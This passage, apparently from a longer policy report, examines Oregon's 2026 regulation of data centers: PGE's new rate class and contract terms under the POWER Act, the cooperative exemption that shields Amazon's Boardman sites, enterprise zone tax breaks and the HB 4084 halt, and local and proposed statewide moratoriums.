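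A data center must pay the full cost of the local distribution equipment that PGE builds for it, through a flat charge that doesn't fall if it uses less power. A customer also pays for any transmission line that PGE builds for it alone. PGE uses a formula called the "peak growth modifier" to divide the cost of other new power plants and transmission lines that it needs because of growing demand. Each customer class pays according to how much it has added to the system's peak. If data centers caused 80% of the growth, they would pay 80% of those costs. They also pay a share of the cost of the older system, as shown in the last column of the table above.

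PGE at first wanted to treat a project as growth-related for only three years, and eventually for ten. The commission's staff, the Citizens' Utility Board and the environmental groups objected, and the commission agreed with them. A project will now stay in the formula until evidence shows that customers' use of the system no longer justifies it. The staff had pointed out that equipment for large customers can last 50 to 70 years, so PGE's limit could have left households sharing the cost for decades.

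A weak point is that PGE first judges which projects are growth-related. The Citizens' Utility Board testified that two Hillsboro substations, Shute and Evergreen, served no residential customers, yet PGE treated them as part of the general system. PGE replied that they served diverse kinds of customers. The commission didn't have enough detail to decide, so it told PGE to study who had caused the upgrades and who was using them.

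The contract terms address the risk that a data center leaves or never grows as large as it promised. A data center must pay for at least 90% of the generation and transmission capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. PGE and the industry wanted 80%, and PGE warned that a higher figure might deter data centers from coming to Oregon. The environmental groups answered that at 80%, a company could reserve 12.5% more capacity for the same minimum bill. PGE's data centers use, on average, 79% of their peak demand, so others can sometimes use roughly a fifth of the capacity. The commission chose 90%, the midpoint between 80% and 100%.

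Contracts last 10 years for a 20-megawatt data center, plus one year for each additional 10 megawatts, up to a total of 30 years. A 100-megawatt data center must sign for 18 years. A data center that leaves early owes the minimum charges for the rest of the contract or for three years, whichever is more, plus any unpaid balance on its local equipment. It can get some of that back if another customer takes over the capacity within three years.

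The commission also added a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers of 100 megawatts or more. It reasoned that very large users raise costs across the region by taking up scarce clean power and transmission capacity, even though nobody can measure the effect precisely. A 100-megawatt data center running at 80% of capacity would pay about $7 million a year. The money will go toward energy efficiency, home repairs and similar help for customers who struggle with their bills. Amazon opposed the surcharge.

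The order could slow construction because PGE can't start supplying a new data center until it has enough emissions-free power to stay on course for the state's clean electricity targets. The commission rejected a request from the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission to pause the new rates until there were protections for vulnerable communities, saying a pause would have kept the old, lower rates in place while still letting data centers connect.

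For PacifiCorp, which does business in Oregon as Pacific Power, the Oregon Public Utility Commission chose to charge each large data center directly. The commission's release *PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs* (November 16, 2026) explains that this suited the company's rural and scattered territory. The framework has the same 1-cent surcharge for very large data centers and depends on agreements that the company and its future customers have yet to sign. Idaho Power may get its own case later, according to slides Moser and Stevens prepared for the Advisory Committee.

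### The July rates

PGE's new rates took effect on July 8, 2026. Rates rose by an average of 29% for data centers and fell by 1.3% for households, 2.1% for commercial customers and 1.4% for other industrial customers, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* (2026). A typical household saves $1.91 a month. *Oregon approves PGE’s 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law* (Samayoa, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for data centers and reports that the increase also applied to large industrial users, but the commission's release shows a decrease for other industrial customers.

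Apart from the surcharge, the commission was dividing revenue it had already approved, so higher bills for data centers paid for lower bills for other customers. The savings are small because data centers still provide a small part of PGE's revenue.

OPB, citing a utility watchdog group, reported that before the law, PGE's data centers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and households paid close to 20. A 29% increase would raise the data center price to a little over 10 cents, still about half the household price. That gap doesn't prove a subsidy, because large customers use power steadily and need less of the local network, so each kilowatt-hour costs less to deliver.

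Households may not keep their savings for long. OPB's *Portland General Electric proposes to raise residential rates by nearly 4%* (2026) reported on July 31 that the company's proposed 2027 increase would add more than $5 to a typical monthly bill, well over twice what the July change saved. PGE wants another $178.8 million a year from all its customers, partly to replace aging equipment, and the Oregon Public Utility Commission expects to decide in June 2027. The POWER Act affects how the commission divides such an increase, but it doesn't limit the total. VanderHart reports that Bob Jenks, who runs the Citizens' Utility Board, expects regulators to move more costs onto data centers as they learn more about them.

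### Why the law doesn't cover Amazon's largest sites

None of this sets the price Amazon pays around Boardman, because its data centers there buy their power through the Umatilla Electric Cooperative.

The POWER Act imposes its obligations on an "electric company," a term defined in an older section of state law. That section, *ORS 757.600* on Public.Law, defines an electric company as a business that distributes electricity to consumers in Oregon, excluding consumer-owned utilities. Electric cooperatives, city utilities and people's utility districts are all consumer-owned utilities.

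Under the act, the Oregon Public Utility Commission reviews only the rates of electric companies, and only electric companies have to sign the required contracts. Someone could still try to argue that the act covers cooperatives, because the commission must create a class for "retail electricity consumers" that run large data centers, and that term includes cooperatives' customers. But the commission's announcement of the May order, *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure to Protect Customers* (2026), also described the law as protection for customers of investor-owned utilities.

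The exclusion could be worth a lot to Amazon. If PGE supplied the one-gigawatt campus that Lay expects near Boardman, Amazon would have to sign a 30-year contract. The surcharge alone would be about $69 million a year if the campus ran at the 79% average of PGE's data centers. PGE warned that strict terms might drive data centers out of Oregon, but didn't mention that they could instead choose a part of Oregon where the terms don't apply.

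### How the cooperative protects its other members

Umatilla Electric has faced this problem for longer than PGE. The East Oregonian's *Industrial development feeds Umatilla Electric Cooperative growth* (2019) reported that industrial customers' share of the cooperative's revenue rose from 24.7% in 2008 to 64.2% in 2018. Over eight years, sales to large commercial and industrial customers grew 500%, while residential sales grew 2.5%. Data centers now account for 80% to 85% of the electricity the cooperative delivers, according to an interview its chief executive, Robert Echenrode, gave to CoBank, a lender to rural cooperatives.

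The cooperative protects its other members mainly by making the data center company pay upfront for major equipment. It breaks a project into smaller packages and gives the company a "not to exceed" cost estimate. When Amazon pays for a transformer before the cooperative buys it, other members don't have to borrow for it or keep paying for it if Amazon leaves. In this respect, the arrangement may be safer than PGE's, which recovers much of the money over the life of a contract.

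Even if a data center pays upfront for equipment, other customers could still share the cost of its electricity. Amazon has announced an arrangement with the cooperative that lets the company choose the power supply for its sites near Boardman and Hermiston, including some renewable power. Depending on the terms, that could keep the cost of Amazon's power separate from other customers' costs.

Amazon says it covers its own costs, and the cooperative's practice supports Lee's testimony that the company pays for grid improvements. Amazon also has a study by the consulting firm E3 of some of its data centers at four utilities, including Umatilla Electric. E3's *Large loads and data centers* (2025) reports that other customers weren't subsidizing the data centers and that some of the centers brought in more revenue than they cost to serve, which could help hold down rates.

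E3 did the work for Amazon, which is a reason for caution, though the finding could still be right. More importantly, E3 compared each data center's payments only with the costs of the utility serving it. A data center can cover those costs and still make power more expensive across the Northwest by using up cheap supply and transmission capacity. The commission found this wider cost too hard to measure when it imposed the surcharge on PGE's largest data centers.

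The cooperative's dependence on one industry is also a risk. When large customers closed or moved overseas after rapid growth in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, cooperatives were left with unneeded equipment and raised rates for their remaining members, according to CoBank's *Key considerations for serving large loads*. If all of Umatilla Electric's data centers left, sales would fall to 15% to 20% of their current level, and each kilowatt-hour sold would have to cover five to almost seven times as much of any remaining shared costs. Amazon is unlikely to abandon billions of dollars' worth of buildings, and upfront payments reduce what other members would owe. The cooperative can also write long terms and exit fees into its contracts, but the POWER Act doesn't require it to.

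The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams and runs much of the region's transmission network, may affect these costs more than the state does. It has proposed a separate policy for large loads. In January 2026, Umatilla Electric Cooperative objected in *BPA TC-27 Large Load Facility Proposal* (2026) that the policy would label a data center a "Large Load Facility" for its lifetime, even after Bonneville had found enough long-term transmission capacity to serve it.

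## The 2026 halt to enterprise zone tax breaks

In March 2026, the Oregon Legislature temporarily barred new data centers from the standard enterprise zone exemption, a property tax break that data centers use mainly around Portland. The measure, which news reports described as a one-year moratorium on data center tax breaks, covers only this exemption. Local governments in Morrow and Umatilla counties can still offer Amazon two others, each lasting up to 15 years.

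### How the exemptions work

Oregon created enterprise zones before data centers existed and set no upper limit on the tax breaks, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Oregon property tax breaks go largely to Big Tech*. A city, county or port sponsors a zone to attract employers. The standard exemption for new buildings and equipment lasts three years. Before 2026, a business could extend it to up to five years by signing an agreement with the sponsor before it started building or hiring (Olen, 2026, *HB 4084 B Staff Measure Summary*). Some rural zones offer a separate long-term exemption.

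The sponsor and the county assessor must both approve a project. *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5* (2026), the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's summary of its June meeting, lists the main requirements. A company generally has to create one new job or increase its jobs in the zone by 10%, whichever is more. For the long-term rural exemption, it must also meet a wage standard of 130% of the county average. If the company falls short, the assessor can cancel the exemption and in some cases collect the taxes it would have owed.

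To join the Strategic Investment Program, a company applies to Business Oregon, the state's economic development agency, and then negotiates with the local government. The company still pays tax on the first $40 million to $150 million of its investment, depending on the project's size, according to Gorman (2026), who spoke to the committee on behalf of Oregon's county assessors. It also owes a "community service fee" of 25% of the exempted tax, up to $3.5 million a year. The fee goes to local taxing districts other than schools. Under either program, the company needs approval before construction starts.

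### What an exemption is worth

Suppose a company invests $1 billion in a data center and would normally owe 1.5% of that in property tax, or $15 million a year. The rate comes from *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, a Business Oregon presentation (Albertine and Held, 2026). Data centers with long-term rural exemptions had invested $15.4 billion and avoided $233.6 million in tax in a year, or about 1.5%. The example holds the tax constant, although equipment loses value as it ages and companies replace it. It also assumes that the Strategic Investment Program taxes the first $100 million.

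| Exemption | Years | Tax avoided per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard enterprise zone | 3 | $15 million | $45 million |
| Long-term rural enterprise zone | 15 | $15 million | $225 million |
| Strategic Investment Program | 15 | $13.5 million | $202.5 million |

Fees reduce these savings. Under the Strategic Investment Program, the community service fee would be about $3.4 million a year, and the company would save about $152 million after the fee. In an enterprise zone, the local school district sets a school support fee of 15% to 30% of the exempted tax. If the company paid 15% in all 15 years of a long-term rural exemption, it would still save about $191 million.

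Local governments can negotiate further payments. Amazon pays $4 million a year for improvements in Umatilla under one agreement, plus $750,000 a year for each data center after the fifth, according to the Daily Tidings' *As Washington Cuts Data Center Tax Breaks, Oregon Lawmakers Consider Expanding*. In Boardman, a nonprofit manages money from the enterprise zone agreements, and residents help decide how to spend it. Torrie Philippi-Griggs, who oversees it, told the Advisory Committee that the nonprofit gives grants to people who move to town and buy homes. She also said one data center company was covering more than 80% of a $240 million school bond.

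The school support fee does less for schools than its name suggests because Oregon evens out school funding across the state. When a district collects more locally, the state contributes less. Tricia Mooney, Hermiston's school superintendent, said her district usually recommends the minimum fee of 15%. That leaves local governments more room to negotiate benefits for the community, while taxpayers elsewhere in Oregon cover more of the cost of Hermiston's schools. The rest of the state therefore has a financial interest in deals that Sykes and other local officials consider a county matter.

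### The $450 million total

The Oregonian calculated that data centers would receive at least $450 million in Oregon property tax breaks in 2026. When lawmakers at the September 8 hearing asked whether that was accurate, Chris Allanach, head of the nonpartisan Legislative Revenue Office, said, "It's pretty close," according to The Corvallis Advocate. His office was still working on its own estimate. Tax Fairness Oregon, an advocacy group, had put the total at $457 million, up from $330 million a year earlier.

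Most of the money comes from the exemptions that the legislature left open. Albertine and Held gave these figures:

| Program | Tax avoided by data centers | By all companies | Where data centers mainly use it | Open to new data centers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard enterprise zone | $39.1 million | $68.3 million | Washington and Multnomah counties | No |
| Long-term rural enterprise zone | $233.6 million | $240.9 million | Crook, Morrow, Umatilla and Wasco counties | Yes |
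| Strategic Investment Program | $32 million (net) | – | Morrow and Umatilla counties | Yes |

Data centers received 57% of the tax breaks in standard zones, 97% of the long-term rural ones and 88% of the two combined. Twelve data center projects shared the $233.6 million, an average of more than $19 million each.

The data center figures add up to about $305 million, well short of $450 million. One likely reason is that the Strategic Investment Program figure is net revenue lost, while the others are taxes avoided. Data centers had invested $11.2 billion under that program, and at a rate of 1.5% they would normally owe about $168 million a year. The standard-zone figure also seems to be a year old, since The Oregonian put data centers' savings in those zones at more than $45 million in the previous tax year and $85 million in the current one. Together, these two differences more than explain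 the gap.

Oregon might not have collected the full $450 million without the tax breaks, because some companies might have built elsewhere. Business Oregon's staff told the Advisory Committee that they couldn't prove how much the incentives influenced companies. Jody Wiser, president of Tax Fairness Oregon's board, believes companies often choose a site first and deal with taxes later. She argued that Oregon would probably still be the cheapest West Coast state for data centers even without the property tax breaks, because it has no sales tax.

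Steve Forrester, the city manager of Prineville, said incentives had helped close the city's original data center deals but that Oregon could now ask for more. His view deserves some weight because Prineville has benefited from data centers. The city collected about $30,000 a month in electricity franchise fees before they came and now gets $10 million to $12 million a year.

### How a bill to extend tax breaks came to halt them

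HB 4084 was Kotek's main economic bill of the 2026 session. It created a fast track for state permits and would have let standard enterprise zones exempt companies from property tax for up to 10 years instead of five. Kotek said the bill was meant for small manufacturers and was "not about data centers," the Portland Mercury reported, but data centers could have used the longer exemption too.

A much stricter amendment, dated February 17, would have barred data centers from all three exemptions, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Staff Measure Summary*. Two days later, the House revenue committee approved the bill 5–1 without it.

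Sen. Jeff Golden, an Ashland Democrat, then planned to propose his own amendment denying tax breaks to data centers and cryptocurrency mines. He co-chaired the budget subcommittee due to hear the bill, but the bill disappeared from the agenda after he made his plan known. KLCC's *Data centers are cut — for now — from a bill* reported that it later turned up in a different budget subcommittee. That same week, Kotek said she wouldn't support changes that excluded data centers from the expanded tax breaks.

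Over the following weekend, Rep. Nancy Nathanson, a Eugene Democrat, proposed a milder amendment that would pause new tax breaks for data centers. The Advisory Committee had just held its first meeting, and she wanted lawmakers to have its recommendations before they made any permanent changes. The second subcommittee approved her amendment on Monday, March 2. Kotek's office said the same day that she supported it because it would "address immediate concerns."

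Nathanson described her proposal as a pause for urban and suburban zones, according to the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026). Other coverage suggested a wider halt. Two days after the vote, OregonLive's *Oregon’s data center tax break moratorium would be narrower than initially described* (2026) reported that the moratorium would not affect rural Oregon, where the data centers and their tax breaks are bigger.

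The full legislature passed the bill by a wide margin that week, and Kotek signed it about a month later. Her office's announcement, *Governor Kotek Signs Bills to Strengthen Oregon’s Economy and Create Jobs* (2026), promoted the faster permits but didn't mention the halt to data center tax breaks.

### Objections from Eastern Oregon

Sen. Mike McLane, a Republican from Powell Butte in Central Oregon, complained that a dispute in the Willamette Valley, which includes Salem and Portland, was affecting people east of the Cascades. He said data centers had created hundreds of long-term jobs in Crook County, which includes Prineville, and that local governments should decide which projects deserved tax breaks.

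The League of Oregon Cities also opposed the bar. Its lobbyist, Alexandra Ring, told lawmakers it would have a "disparate impact" on communities such as Prineville, Hermiston and Redmond. She argued that these places had used enterprise zones and data centers to bring in hundreds of living-wage jobs, McCarty reported in *Oregon lawmakers advance one-year moratorium on tax breaks for data centers*.

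The most detailed objection came from Mark Morgan, Hermiston's assistant city manager, who also runs the Greater Hermiston Enterprise Zone. In *HB4084*, a memo to the subcommittee, Morgan (2026) warned that companies would invest elsewhere during the pause and that Oregon would permanently lose the resulting tax revenue. He expected construction unions to struggle to find other work for their members, because they would need to keep workers available for when the pause ended. He also thought local officials would turn to other incentives that still brought in data centers but on worse terms for the public.

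These arguments would be stronger against a bar on the long-term rural exemption, which Crook, Morrow and Umatilla counties can still offer and which is worth five times as much as the standard exemption in the $1 billion example. The jobs case for data center incentives is also weakest in the standard zones. The Oregonian found that 11 data centers in Hillsboro averaged about 26 full-time employees and $7.6 million each in tax breaks for the year, or roughly $294,000 per employee.

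Morgan made a better point when he predicted that the amendment would set a precedent for further limits on local control. Nine months later, the Advisory Committee recommended halving tax incentives for all future data centers, with no exception for rural areas.

### What the halt covers

The law's reach is narrow because of its wording. The Oregon Legislature's *House Amendments to B-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026) bars companies from being "authorized under ORS 285C.140" for data center projects, and that section covers approval for the standard exemption. The long-term rural exemption requires a separate certification, under rules elsewhere in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 285C*, and the Strategic Investment Program has its own approval process. The February amendment that lawmakers rejected contained a separate ban for each.

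Business Oregon, which helps run the state's property tax incentive programs, lists data centers as eligible for the long-term rural enterprise zone exemption. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described the halt as applying to the state's "largest property tax incentive program" and named only the Strategic Investment Program as an alternative, which gives the impression that no enterprise zone can offer a new data center a tax break.

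The halt took effect on June 5, 2026. Data centers that already had tax breaks kept them, and companies with approved projects can still claim theirs once they build, which gave developers a reason to apply early. In June, land-use advocates sued Hillsboro and Washington County, alleging that the city had improperly granted tax breaks to companies that rushed to file before the deadline. Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs expected data centers to receive $84 million in tax breaks in 2026. The City of Hillsboro says its staff cannot refuse an application that meets the standards in force when the company applies.

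If lawmakers adjourn in late June 2027, as they usually do in odd-numbered years, the halt will end 90 days later, in late September, nearly 16 months after it began. The law also limits data centers in standard zones to three years of exemption, while other companies can now get up to 10. The three-year limit is outside the law's temporary section and appears to have no end date.

### What it means for Amazon

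The halt does little to raise the cost of Amazon's next projects in Morrow and Umatilla counties. It affects the standard three-year exemption, which Amazon has little reason to choose when it can negotiate for 15 years. Local officials could still approve a long-term exemption for the "exascale" campus near Boardman if it meets the requirements.

Some of the region's future tax breaks are already approved. Business Oregon counted 10 data center projects approved for the long-term rural exemption but not yet receiving it, and one more in the Strategic Investment Program. It didn't list them by county, but data centers use the rural exemption mainly in four counties, including Morrow and Umatilla, and the Strategic Investment Program mainly in those two.

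Companies can still negotiate more of these agreements during Kotek's permit pause. They need the tax approval before construction, so they can work on it while their DEQ permits are on hold. The Advisory Committee's report gives them a reason to hurry, because its proposed cut would apply to future development. Halving the rural exemption would cost the company in the example $112.5 million over 15 years, before fees.

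The committee also wants the length of an exemption to reflect how long the property is likely to last, McNamara reported. This could affect Amazon as much as the cut itself, because a server that becomes obsolete after five or six years may never be taxed under a 15-year exemption. A shorter exemption would let Morrow or Umatilla County tax the server while it still had some value. The committee would keep some tax breaks so that local governments have something to bargain with, and it recommends setting the school support fee at 30%, twice what Hermiston usually asks for.

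## Local moratoriums in Hillsboro, Salem and Hood River

A city or county that doesn't want more data centers can stop accepting applications to build them, a stronger step than withholding tax breaks. Oregon has had a law on such moratoriums since 1980, and by December 2026 several cities, none of them in Morrow or Umatilla county, had used it or tried something similar.

### The 1980 law

The legislature recognized that halting development can hurt property owners and neighboring communities, but that a short, narrow moratorium may be "both necessary and desirable." Sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute* (2025) require a local government to hold a public hearing on a moratorium, notify the state's Department of Land Conservation and Development at least 45 days before the final hearing, and justify the moratorium in written findings.

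One acceptable justification for a moratorium is a shortage of public facilities, such as water and sewer systems. A city has to estimate how far new development would exceed their capacity, work out how much of that capacity it has already promised, and limit the moratorium to the areas that would run short.

Without a shortage, the city or county must show a "compelling need." It has to find that its existing rules can't prevent "irrevocable public harm" and explain why other measures wouldn't work. In urban areas, it must also leave enough room for housing and industry, have the staff and money to finish any new rules in time, and find that the harm outweighs the effects on other local governments.

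| Justification | Type of land | Initial limit | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of public facilities | Urban, or planned for urban growth | Six months after the city adopts a plan to fix the shortage, which is due within 60 days | Up to three, of six months each |
| Compelling need | Urban, or planned for urban growth | 120 days | Up to six months each |
| Compelling need | Rural | None stated | – |

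The three-extension limit appears in the section on facility shortages, but its wording, "no moratorium shall be extended more than three times," could be read to cover the other kind of moratorium too. For each extension, the city must hold another hearing and show that the problem still exists and that the city is making reasonable progress.

Opponents can challenge a moratorium only before the Land Use Board of Appeals, a state body that reviews local planning decisions. Another local government, a state agency or anyone whose interests are "substantially affected" can bring a case. The board accepts a city's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, but it must invalidate a moratorium that breaks the law.

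In a 2007 case about a Portland moratorium, the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals ruled that the city had to explain why it had rejected a change that seemed to allow some development without worsening a transportation shortage. A year later, the Court of Appeals held in a case between the same parties that a city can't amend a moratorium without repeating the adoption procedure, according to Public.Law's *ORS 197.520*. A city also can't avoid the law by calling its action something else. In 1999 the board decided that Stayton had imposed a moratorium by refusing to consider annexation requests until it had updated its inventory of buildable land.

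### Hillsboro

Bartholomew (2026) reported in *Hillsboro residents push back on ‘data center explosion’* that more than 200 people packed a Hillsboro City Council meeting on June 2, 2026, many of them angry about tax exemptions for several planned data centers. The council unanimously adopted a 120-day moratorium at a special meeting on July 27. If the city followed the state's timetable, it must have sent its notice by June 12, ten days after the protest.

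Hillsboro's moratorium covers new and expanded data centers and battery storage facilities only where they would be a "primary use" of the site. The City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) defines a primary use as one that exceeds 20% of the floor space, 20% of the original construction value, or 20% or 20 megawatts of the electrical capacity. A chip factory could still add a server room that stays below these limits.

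Because Hillsboro's moratorium stopped new applications, companies that had already applied could continue. The city had 21 data center sites built, under construction or seeking permits, on a total of 470 acres, according to Daily Tidings' *Hillsboro Pauses New Data Centers for 120 Days*. Sixteen were already built, so as many as five more could still be completed.

The council said it needed time to study the industry before setting long-term rules. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro*, the legal findings identify enough possible concerns to justify a study but "do not conclude" that data centers or battery storage harm the city's environment or economy.

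The council's list of open questions is candid, but it may be a legal weakness. The 120-day limit suggests that the council relied on compelling need, which requires a finding about irrevocable harm. A developer could have argued that the list doesn't meet that test. No developer is known to have tried, perhaps because a four-month delay wasn't worth a legal challenge.

In October, during the moratorium, the council unanimously approved zoning rules on where data centers and battery storage can go and how companies must seek approval. Another set of rules, on design and development standards, is due in winter and spring 2027, along with changes to the city's enterprise zone policy. The city moved staff onto this work and warned that its housing code changes might take longer as a result.

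The moratorium was due to expire on November 24. The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026) reported that the council would vote on November 17 whether to extend it until late May 2027. It is unclear how the council voted. An extension seems likely, since the earlier votes were unanimous and the second set of rules isn't finished. If the moratorium lapsed, developers can apply again under the October zoning rules, although Kotek's permit pause still applies.

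### Salem

Salem's council was due to discuss a citywide moratorium on August 3, three days after Verrus applied to build on private land, so it had very little chance of acting before the application. It is unclear whether the council adopted a moratorium.

The council learned about the project on July 13. Even if it had sent the state a notice the next day, it couldn't have held its final hearing before August 28, four weeks after the company filed its application. The city's non-disclosure agreement may therefore have prevented the council from pausing data centers before an application arrived.

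Oregon cities generally have to judge a land use application by the rules in force when the company first filed it. This applies even to an incomplete application, provided the company supplies the missing information within 180 days. Verrus has until January 27, 2027. If it meets that deadline, a moratorium adopted after July 31 probably won't apply to the project. If the application becomes void, Verrus will have to reapply, and a moratorium in force at that time could stop the project. Later phases of the campus are also more vulnerable to a moratorium because the current application covers only the first phase.

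### Hood River

The City of Hood River, in the Columbia River Gorge, acted three months before Hillsboro. On April 27 its council unanimously approved a moratorium on data center development until December 31, Columbia Gorge News reported. No company had applied to build a data center there.

Councilor Doug Stepina, who proposed the pause, was concerned about data centers' environmental effects and what he saw as overstated job promises. The city's development code also had no specific rules for data centers. Columbia Gorge News had reported earlier that the city was already rewriting the code and expected to finish by the fall.

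The pause had almost no practical effect in Hood River. A standard data center needs about 40 acres, and no commercial or industrial parcel in the city could hold one, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*. Councilor Anna Cavaleri called the resolution "a solution looking for a problem" but voted to have staff draft it.

The planned eight-month moratorium might not have survived a legal challenge. It was twice as long as the initial limit for an urban moratorium based on compelling need, and Stepina's reasons for it had little to do with a shortage of public facilities. *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026) calls Hillsboro the first city in the state to enact one, which is probably right in the sense that Hillsboro was the first to use the state law.

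The Hood River City Council renewed its data center pause in November. In *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*, Walker called the resolution "largely symbolic" but wrote that it put the council's concerns about large data centers on record.

### Kotek's endorsement and the other cities

On August 7, Kotek announced that she supported "locally-set moratoriums" until the state could review her Advisory Committee's findings and the legislature could consider a new law in 2027. She said local governments were "doing the right thing," according to the Oregon Governor's Office. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses* reported that Drazan, her election opponent, held a similar position.

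The endorsement gave cities political support but no new powers, and they still had to follow the 1980 law. That law's time limits don't fit Kotek's plan very well. Even with a full six-month extension, Hillsboro's moratorium would end about a month before lawmakers usually adjourn, so the council might need to extend it again to cover the whole session.

Woodburn, a city between Portland and Salem, adopted a moratorium in September. Officials said the city might not be able to supply the large amounts of water data centers often need, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026). If Woodburn has the figures to support it, that concern fits the law's public facilities test better than Hillsboro's reasons fit the compelling need test.

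Several governments in the Portland area considered a moratorium but stopped short of adopting one:

- Washington County declined to pause applications. Its commissioners agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging public concern and left open the possibility of reconsidering.
- Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a ban, without a formal moratorium.
- Tigard told its staff to stop work on the idea.
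- A Portland council committee passed a resolution against non-disclosure agreements with data center builders. A proposed amendment said the council intended to pursue a moratorium or zoning limits for hyperscale data centers.

Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now* is the source for the first three cases. It noted that a large data center seemed unlikely in Beaverton or Tigard anyway. Willamette Week's *Council Advances Resolution Opposing NDAs in Data Center Talks* (2026) is the source for the Portland resolution.

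Washington County's commissioners called their approach "a de facto moratorium," which is a risky description. A resolution about public concern doesn't stop anyone from applying. If the county routinely held back building permits, state law would require it to adopt either a formal moratorium or a separate strategy for managing its public facilities.

### No moratorium in Morrow or Umatilla county

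As of early December, no local government in Morrow or Umatilla county appears to have considered a moratorium on data centers. Oregon Rural Action said in July that it would seek one covering both counties, but the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County have since gone to court to restart permitting.

The 1980 law would give these counties more freedom than it gives Hillsboro. The 120-day limit doesn't apply to rural land, so Morrow County could pause data centers outside its towns for longer if it had a work plan and a schedule. Commissioners could cite the nitrate in household wells as a serious public harm, but they would have to show that new data centers would add to it and that existing rules couldn't prevent this. That would be difficult with so few measurements.

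The law lets people challenge a moratorium but not force a county to adopt one. Sykes told Sierra that the decision "should be left to the counties," but Morrow County had shown no interest in using a moratorium to stop Amazon.

The counties' finances help explain the difference. Morrow County gets a far larger share of its property tax from data centers than Washington County does. Hillsboro can afford to wait for a study, and Hood River had no projects to lose. A moratorium in Boardman or Umatilla would threaten money that officials already plan to spend.

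In October, OPB reported that rural leaders felt blindsided by Kotek's permit pause. They had some reason to be surprised, because in August she had supported moratoriums that communities chose, and two months later she held up projects in places that had decided against one.

Moratoriums around Portland could send some projects east. State law requires a city claiming compelling need to consider how its moratorium would shift demand for development to other places. That shift may be small, because companies often choose Hillsboro for its undersea cable connections, which Boardman can't match. Until July 2027, Kotek's permit pause also makes it harder for a company turned away by Hillsboro to build in Morrow County instead.

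## The proposed statewide moratorium and the 2026 election

A statewide moratorium would apply in Morrow and Umatilla counties whether or not their commissioners wanted one. Supporters hope the legislature will pass it in the session that opens in January 2027. Emily Waldron of the Data Center Defiance Coalition told the September 8 rally that rural communities hadn't managed to update their codes to deal with data centers. She said only the state "can give us enough time," Food & Water Watch reported.

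### The Responsible Data Center Development Act

In early August, four Democratic lawmakers and two candidates announced the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop new, large data centers for three years. The groups that organized the rally, including Food & Water Watch, Oregon Rural Action and Columbia Riverkeeper, support it, according to The Corvallis Advocate.

It is unclear how the sponsors define "large," which projects they would exempt, and whether the state could lift the moratorium early. The text could also change a lot before a vote. HB 4084, for example, began as an extension of tax breaks and ended up halting some of them for data centers.

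Around Boardman, the size threshold may matter less than whether the state measures whole campuses or individual buildings. The POWER Act applies at 20 megawatts, New York's permit pause at 50, and a common rule of thumb for hyperscale data centers is 100. Amazon's 14 campuses in the Lower Umatilla Basin have an average of about 260 megawatts of backup generators each, so a typical campus would probably exceed any of these thresholds. But the campuses have about 45 buildings in total, with an average of roughly 80 megawatts of generators per building, so a 100-megawatt threshold could miss many buildings if each were measured separately. Counting a whole campus as one site, as the POWER Act does, would avoid this.

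It is also unclear whether the moratorium would cover expansions. News reports describe a pause on new data centers, while Food & Water Watch wants to stop "new and expanding" ones. If expansions are exempt, Amazon could keep adding buildings to its existing campuses but would still have to wait to start the "exascale" campus on its new land near Boardman.

Three years seems long if the only purpose is to write better rules. The Advisory Committee finished its work in 11 months, and the state took about as long to redo its climate rules after losing the NW Natural case. The extra time would be more useful for slower work, such as measuring how much data centers add to groundwater nitrate.

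### Kotek's version

Kotek told the rally that she supported a moratorium until data center development was "done on our terms." She didn't endorse the three-year bill or say how long her moratorium should last. KLCC still called the statement a significant escalation, because she had said she would wait for her Advisory Committee before deciding on statewide policy.

A moratorium that depends on conditions could last a few months or much longer than three years. Lawmakers would have to put the conditions in the law and decide who judges whether a company or the state has met them. Otherwise, companies couldn't plan around the moratorium, nor could residents be sure it would last.

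Kotek doesn't seem to want a permanent ban. In a television interview shortly before the rally, she said of data center growth, "I think we should over time," provided that companies managed their energy and water use and offered good jobs. *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (Nanguneri, 2026) also reported that she planned a 2027 bill on energy, water and labor standards. Her spokesperson said she would add other provisions after the Advisory Committee finished, so the committee's recommendations are probably the best guide to what "our terms" might mean.

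### The Advisory Committee's task

The committee's co-chairs are Margaret Hoffman of the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which does energy planning for the region, and Michael Jung, an energy and climate policy specialist. Oregon Department of Energy's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee* lists the other five members:

- Dan Dorran, chair of the Umatilla County commission
- Greg Dotson, associate professor at the University of Oregon
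- Bill Edmonds, adjunct professor at the University of Portland
- Tim Miller, director of Oregon Business for Climate
- Jean Wilson, operating partner at the investment firm Sandbrook Capital

Kotek asked the state's Data Center Advisory Committee for a "comprehensive regulatory framework" that would let Oregon pursue economic development while keeping utility costs and environmental effects sustainable. The state's *Data Center Advisory Committee Charge* (2026) also called for clear criteria on where data centers can go "before further development occurs." Oregon's two US senators later asked the committee to consider issues including noise, the rezoning of farmland and tribal treaty rights (Sen. Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Merkley Ask State Data Center Advisory Committee to Consider Multiple Issues*, 2026).

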